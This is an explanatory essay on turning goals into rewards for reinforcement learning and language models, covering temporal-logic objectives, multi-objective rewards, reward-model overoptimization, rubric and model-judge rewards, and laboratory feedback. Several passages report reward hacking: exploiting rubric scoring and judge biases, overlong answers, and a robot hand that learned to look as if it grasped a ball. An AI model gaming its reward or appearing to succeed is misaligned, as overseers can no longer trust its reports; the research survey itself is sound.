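Some goals concern the whole future. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, which is hard to write as a reward. Linear temporal logic, a language that engineers first used for checking computer systems, makes such goals easy to state. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

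| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *a* | *a* is true at the next step |
| F *a* | *a* is true eventually, now or at some later step |
| G *a* | *a* is true now and always |
| *a* U *b* | *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, and *b* does become true |

Operators can be combined. For example, G F *base* means "always eventually return to base", so at every moment another visit to base is still to come. Adding "and G not *collision*" also requires that the patrol never hits anything. Every endless run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and the formally specified objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

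A discounted reward can distort even the simplest of these goals, F *base*. Suppose a robot earns one point when it first reaches base. A safe route always gets there in 20 steps, while a risky one takes two steps but leaves the robot stuck half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, and the risky one $0.5\times0.9^2$, or 0.41, so the robot learns to take the risky route. Raising the factor to 0.99 makes the safe route worth more, but not if it takes 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation into discounted rewards avoids the problem in every environment, even if near-optimal behaviour is good enough.

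A learner could instead work on the formula directly, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a limit on this too, in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They asked when a learner can give a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula and $V^{*}$ is the highest probability possible. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the learner must come within five percentage points of the best policy at least nine times out of ten. It has to achieve this after a number of practice steps fixed in advance, using only $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach base within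 100 steps" passes, but "eventually reach base" and "always eventually return to base" do not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't easily tell apart. Imagine a robot with two buttons. Each press of the right button has a probability $p$ of opening the way to base. Each press of the wrong one has the same probability of dropping the robot into a pit for good. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the right button is certain to reach base eventually, however small $p$ is, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never will. Until a practice press has some effect, the learner can only guess which is which. To be right with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

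$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

practice presses. For 90% confidence, that is 16 presses if $p$ is one in ten, 1,609 if it is one in 1,000, and about 1.6 million if it is one in a million. The learner doesn't know $p$, so no number fixed in advance is always enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses to reach base and $p$ is one in 10,000, even the right button succeeds less than 1% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point. If $p$ is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot can find the right button with a reasonable amount of practice. Knowing more about the environment also helps. An engineer who knows that $p$ is at least one in 100 can be 90% confident of choosing the right button after 161 presses. Yang and colleagues also mention algorithms that report whatever accuracy they have achieved,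 which may be none, and versions of the logic with less demanding meanings.

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) later showed that a guarantee is possible whenever a program can calculate an objective's score to any desired accuracy from a long enough beginning of a run. Discounted reward meets this condition because distant rewards hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps account for 99% of the highest possible return, and with 0.999 the first 4,603 steps do. The goal "always eventually return to base" doesn't meet the condition, because a robot that has come back a thousand times may never do so again, so no finite recording shows whether it has met the goal.

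These results partly answer whether general methods can optimise "any formally specified objective". A general method exists for every objective that meets the 2023 condition, although the theorem does not give a practical limit on how much practice it needs. For many other objectives, no amount of practice chosen in advance is enough in every environment. That is the worst case, and a robot in a building where doors open reliably will probably learn its patrol without trouble.

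Palasamudram and colleagues showed in 2026 that a learner without a deadline can still eventually find an optimal policy. Their algorithm works in stages, first assuming that no possible event has a probability below one half, then below one quarter, then one eighth, and so on. At each stage it practises for as long as that assumption requires and outputs the policy that looks best. Eventually the assumption is correct and the estimates are accurate enough to separate the best policies from the rest. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it outputs is optimal. The method extends to all of linear temporal logic, so the in-principle claim still holds in a weak form. But the learner can't detect when it has reached that stage, just as a search for the shortest program can't, in general, detect when it should stop.

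### Several rewards in place of one

Many of the goals that are hard to express as a single reward involve two things people want that conflict. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose giving the learner a separate reward for each objective and a function that describes how its user would trade them off. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Sutton was blunter after a 2015 talk by Vamplew's group, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

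Maximising a weighted sum doesn't always produce the policy people want. Suppose the delivery company's vehicles have batteries that hold only 10 units, so the limit applies every day and plan A is the best available. A designer who didn't know this might set the reward to income minus a price for each unit of energy. Plan A beats B only if the price is above 6.67, and beats C only if it is below 5, so no price gives A the highest reward. If the limit applied only to average energy use, the company would lose nothing, because it could use B on 57% of days and C on the rest, earning 65.7 on average for the same energy as A. But B needs more energy than the batteries hold, so the company can't use it on any day.

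One remedy is to combine income and energy with a nonlinear rule. For example, a penalty of 50 on any day when energy use exceeds 10 units reduces plan B's score to 50 and makes A the best. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such rules work but point out their drawbacks. If a total can fall as well as rise, the designer may not be able to apply the rule until the end of the task, so the reward becomes sparse. The learner also has to keep its running totals as part of the state. Because the rule applies to each run separately, it can't express a limit on the average over many runs.

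*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) nevertheless recommends weighted sums, because they are easier to compute with and to interpret. Designers can put the complications into the terms themselves, for example with a term that is 1 if the day's energy use exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. People then compare pairs of behaviours, and the method rules out any weights that conflict with their preferences. This helps designers choose the weights, but only after somebody has thought of the right terms.

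Separate rewards have a clearer advantage when priorities change. A learner trained on one combined reward needs retraining if the weights change. Some multi-objective methods learn good policies for many trade-offs at once, so a user can switch between them immediately. For AlphaChip, whose weights engineers had to choose in advance, such a method could have produced a range of layouts from a single training run. Separate rewards can also explain a learner's choices. A vehicle might report that it turned left because this halved the risk of a collision, although it took a few seconds longer.

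These methods need more computation, and Vamplew and colleagues estimate that they make up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. One commenter on their post saw little point in splitting the reward into channels, since people would still have to supply all the information about their values. That is true of the trade-off function, which somebody has to write or learn from users' choices. Vamplew and colleagues answer that people find it easier to state several objectives and a trade-off than to build one number that captures everything. They have some evidence from their work on preventing harmful side effects, where a learner with a single reward took much more time and effort to tune for safe behaviour on some problems.

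## Writing, advice and laboratory science: work without a clean metric

People have no agreed quantity to measure for an essay or a piece of medical advice, whereas a delivery company can measure its income and energy use even if people disagree about how to weigh them. To train a model to write essays or give medical advice, developers need a substitute for a formal reward. They can learn one from people's choices, have another model mark answers against a list of criteria, or measure what happens when somebody acts on the answer.

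### Learning a score from people's choices

Few people could rate poems out of 100 consistently, but most can say which of two poems they prefer. A reward model turns such choices into scores. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices that people really made are as probable as possible. If 60% of judges prefer A, for example, its score should end up about 0.41 higher than B's.

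The reward model can then score any number of new answers without further work from the judges, and a language model can train on those scores by reinforcement learning. But the formula assumes that all answers fit on one scale, so it can't reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push such a score before it becomes misleading. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

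The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. This shifts the model's behaviour away from where it started, and the usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

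$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$, and $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$ for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The table works through the first formula with invented values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Quality is in standard deviations above the average answer of the original model.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True quality of the chosen answer |
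|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With 60,000 answers, a third of the gain is gone, and with 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than the first one the model wrote. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning. Somebody has to keep checking samples in another way to find the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the outcome for 60,000 well.

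Random error in the scores explains only part of the pattern. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better. Quality rises half as fast as the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give long answers high scores even where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

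Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for straying from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger ones.

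The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so it also left out an error that human judges can make, which is to prefer an answer that only looks right. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### What more comparisons can buy

Later studies have found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits some newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

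Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of human choices can support. In their mathematical model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, some of the information in the comparisons goes to waste. If it is much larger, the developer risks passing the peak.

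Doubling the gain means quadrupling the logarithm, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need $10^{12}$. At one comparison a minute, that would take about 1.9 million years. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ only slightly better than $\log M$, but returns diminish steeply under either formula.

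Cheaper computing can't remove this limit on the practical claim, because the scarce resource is human judgement. Developers can use that judgement better by having people compare the model's latest answers, so that the reward model learns about strange answers before they become common. Gao and colleagues calculate that several such rounds should raise the peak but would not remove the effect of random error.

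### Marking schemes

A reward model outputs a score without reasons. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "tells the patient to seek urgent care". A language model acting as judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward combines the results.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tried this for medical questions. A strong language model used a reference answer to write a separate rubric for each question, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A much smaller model was then trained on the questions with the method DeepSeek used for mathematics, which compares several attempts at the same question. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, the best version scored more than a quarter higher than a model trained on a judge's overall marks without a rubric. In the best version, the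 judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark. This worked better than the more formal reward, which added up the criteria with fixed weights.

A rubric's scoring formula affects what it rewards. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 4 for suggesting a dangerous dose. HealthBench divides the total by the 8 points available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used a variant that gives credit for avoiding a fault, which here makes 12 points available.

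| Answer | Points subtracted for the fault | Credit for avoiding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends urgent care, no dangerous dose | 62.5% | 75% |
| Recommends urgent care and a dangerous dose | 12.5% | 42% |
| Blank page | 0% | 33% |

A blank page scores a third of the marks under the variant, and a dangerous suggestion lowers the score by 33 percentage points instead of 50.

About 90% of the criteria in the study's own medical rubrics checked for something that should be present and under 9% for something that should be absent, compared with 76% and 22.5% in HealthBench. A rubric that mostly lists things to include gives higher scores to answers that include everything, whether or not the patient needs it. The patterns the study found in training also appeared on HealthBench, but more weakly, which is consistent with its more balanced criteria.

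Applying a rubric is probably easier than writing a good one. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, found that its model judge agreed closely with experts when both marked the same answers against the same rubric. Such agreement doesn't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

### Language models as judges

Model judges are known to sometimes favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because it resembles their own writing. Showing the answers in both orders helps with position bias. Verdicts also vary from one run to the next, so *Rubricon* obtains three for every criterion.

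A judge that marks from 1 to 5 will also give many pairs of answers the same mark, and a learner gets no information from comparing tied answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most ties by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the most likely mark for both answers is 4, with a probability of 60%. For the first answer, the probability of a 5 is 30% and of a 3 is 10%, and for the second these are reversed. The average marks are 4.2 and 3.8, so the first answer wins. The method also uses a finer scale, repeats the evaluation, and replaces one broad question with several narrow ones.

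Narrow questions help because a judge given a compound question often focuses on whichever part stands out most. For coding agents, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* asked separately whether the work met the requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

Kwok and colleagues report the best results so far on four benchmarks: 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 87.4% on RoboRewardBench and 73.3% on MedAgentBench. The judge's scores also worked as rewards, helping learning systems in robotics and mathematics improve with less practice. These are good results for a method that needs no extra training, but they come from coding, robotics and medical tasks where the researchers had some independent way to check whether the judge was right. Nobody can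 calculate a judge's accuracy on short stories this way, so the best available test is whether it agrees with people, who disagree with one another.

The judge's remaining errors also matter more in training than in a benchmark, because a learner can exploit a consistent error, such as a preference for length, for as long as training lasts. This is the same kind of reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a test suite.

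### Testing designs in the laboratory

A measurement of the world doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For example, a laboratory can make a protein and test whether it sticks to its target without anyone having to judge the design. But such tests are slow, and a single result gives little information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, mostly molecules that matter in medicine. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose the candidates, which the company Onava made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. The Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks these down by target as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1, so more than half of the successes came from a single target.

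With only 322 tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 14%. To detect an improvement from 11% to 13%, a developer would need to test about 2,100 designs from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Computer predictions are much faster, but they are only proxies for laboratory results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that in a simulated test of designing proteins around a fixed feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised program. The comparison looks less favourable to OpenAI in the laboratory, where the original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of its designs bound their targets. This shows why designs have to be tested in a laboratory, but it doesn't prove that the simulated test is misleading, because the two comparisons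 involve different OpenAI models and the targets were not all the same.

The models did much better when they started from a working design. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound their target. To be useful as a medicine, a protein must also avoid binding to other things, remain stable, and have the right effect in the body without harming the patient. Each of these requires further tests, the last of which need human volunteers.

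Laboratory experiments can also supply the feedback. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. The goal was to lower the cost per gram, which is close to a formally specified objective. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous best. This is evidence that the method can work on physical experiments at a scale a company can afford. But three of those rounds took two months, whereas AlphaZero played 36,000 games in less than half a minute.

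The result also depends on what the robots measured, since all the optimisation was for one fluorescent protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that when the researchers tried twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six. In one round, a unit conversion error produced a plate containing only two sugars. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

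### Rewards from consequences

In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed using measurements like these as the main source of reward. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that AI has relied too much on human data and that the next systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of one short conversation.

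Silver and Sutton object to the usual human feedback because judges give it before seeing the results. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it can only guess how the cake will taste. A system that learns from such ratings can't discover a recipe that the raters underestimate. They argue that the reward should be *grounded*, meaning that it comes from the environment. People can still supply it, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether they liked it. Other grounded signals include pulse rate, exam results and the strength of a new material.

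Thousands of such signals exist, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to pursue. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine them into one reward according to what the user wants. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and it starts by giving equal weight to daily steps and hours of sleep. Each day it learns more about which advice raises the combined reward. At the end of the month the user reports being exhausted, and the system gives sleep more weight, because its higher goal is good feedback from the user and the measured signals are a means to that.

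DeepMind's learned update rule has a similar two-level structure, in which an outer process adjusts the learners' objectives. That process could check its progress against game scores billions of times. The fitness assistant gets only twelve reports a year from each user, far too few to set the weights of 20 signals for one person. It would have to pool reports from many users, who don't all want the same thing. A user may also report being tired for reasons unrelated to the advice.

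User satisfaction is itself a proxy. A patient may be happier with a doctor who prescribes unnecessary antibiotics. Silver and Sutton argue that a reward that can change is safer than a fixed one because people can object before the damage becomes severe, though they do not promise perfect alignment. This works best when the harm appears quickly and the user can recognise it. Silver and Sutton also accept that physical experience limits the speed of progress, so trials of a new drug would still take as long as the drug takes to act.

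### Two companies and a world too big to simulate

Both men have since founded companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest first funding round so far, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its recruits include Junhyuk Oh, who worked on AlphaStar and the learned update rule. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply the computing for what it calls "superlearners".

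Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as a system that keeps learning in use and consumes about 20 watts, as much as a human brain. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". The two founders of this approach have thus made nearly opposite bets on computing power.

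Neither company seems to have published results from a trained system yet. Silver's earlier record is strong, but it comes from games, where the reward was exact. Sutton can cite 2024 work from the University of Alberta showing that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on one task after another, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says such ideas also make forgetting "totally curable". However, the 2024 experiments were mainly about learning new things, which is a different problem from keeping old knowledge.

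Oak Lab is based on what Sutton and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains many other agents, each of which may be as complicated as the learner. A learner can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, and the best approximation keeps changing with the learner's circumstances. They conclude that learning should never stop, and Sutton regards training on artificial data as "a big mistake".

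If they are right, an AI adviser or laboratory scientist can't rely on a perfect simulator as AlphaZero did, and will have to get much of its practice in the real world, where it has to wait for results.

The hypothesis is hard to dispute if it is about complete simulators, but a simulator can leave out almost everything and still be useful. Engineers train robots to walk in simulations that omit most of physics, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without tracking every atom as the protein folds. A simulator needs to include the things that the goal depends on. Engineers can list most of these for a robot's balance. The list for advice to someone who is thinking of leaving a job might include the person's savings, marriage and temperament, and the next two years of the economy.

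### Whether a number changes the goal

All these methods turn a goal into a number, and some critics object that a value-laden goal is lost in the process. Suppose a magazine wants better short stories and trains a model on readers' ratings. Stories that please most readers will score higher than a difficult story that a few people remember for years, so the model will be optimised for popularity rather than quality.

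The same problem arises with the 60% of judges who preferred answer A. A reward model represents their majority as a lead of 0.41 points for A, and a language model that maximises the score will then give A to everybody, including the 40% who wanted B. This happens even when training works as intended, because a single score, like a single verifier, can't satisfy people who want different things.

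Using a number to measure something can also change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier, and after a while cares about the count for its own sake. If a writing assistant is trained on ratings, and its users then learn from its prose what good writing sounds like, their later ratings will seem to confirm that the measure was right.

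The usual reply is that people already work to imperfect measures. Universities grade essays and publishers count sales, and people still write good essays and novels. Silver and Sutton make a version of this argument, pointing out that people constantly set goals for one another and revise them when they notice somebody exploiting a goal or neglecting its purpose. On this view, a machine's reward needs the same supervision as an employee's target, and nobody should expect it to be perfect.

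The comparison is fair up to a point, but people seldom optimise their measures very hard. A novelist who shows an editor three drafts is near the top of the best-of-$n$ table, where $n$ is small and selecting by a rough score is almost entirely beneficial. A training run can optimise much harder, which puts it further down the table. Most novelists also care about the book itself, and would refuse some changes that would sell more copies.

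Language models have some of this restraint because they start from an enormous amount of human writing, and limiting the KL divergence from the starting model keeps them close to it. The limit also restricts improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy with a divergence of $K$ can be at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations better than the one it started from, or about 2.8 when $K$ is 4, even if the reward is perfect. A developer who doesn't trust the measure can therefore use the limit to make a model's writing safer, but the limit also prevents the writing from becoming far better than it was at the start.

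This kind of caution doesn't help the 40% who wanted answer B, because they lose out when everyone shares one score. A developer could keep separate scores for different groups, as in multi-objective learning, or let the assistant ask each user what they want. Either would help when users differ in taste, but neither would settle what the assistant should do when a user wants an answer that a doctor thinks is bad for them.
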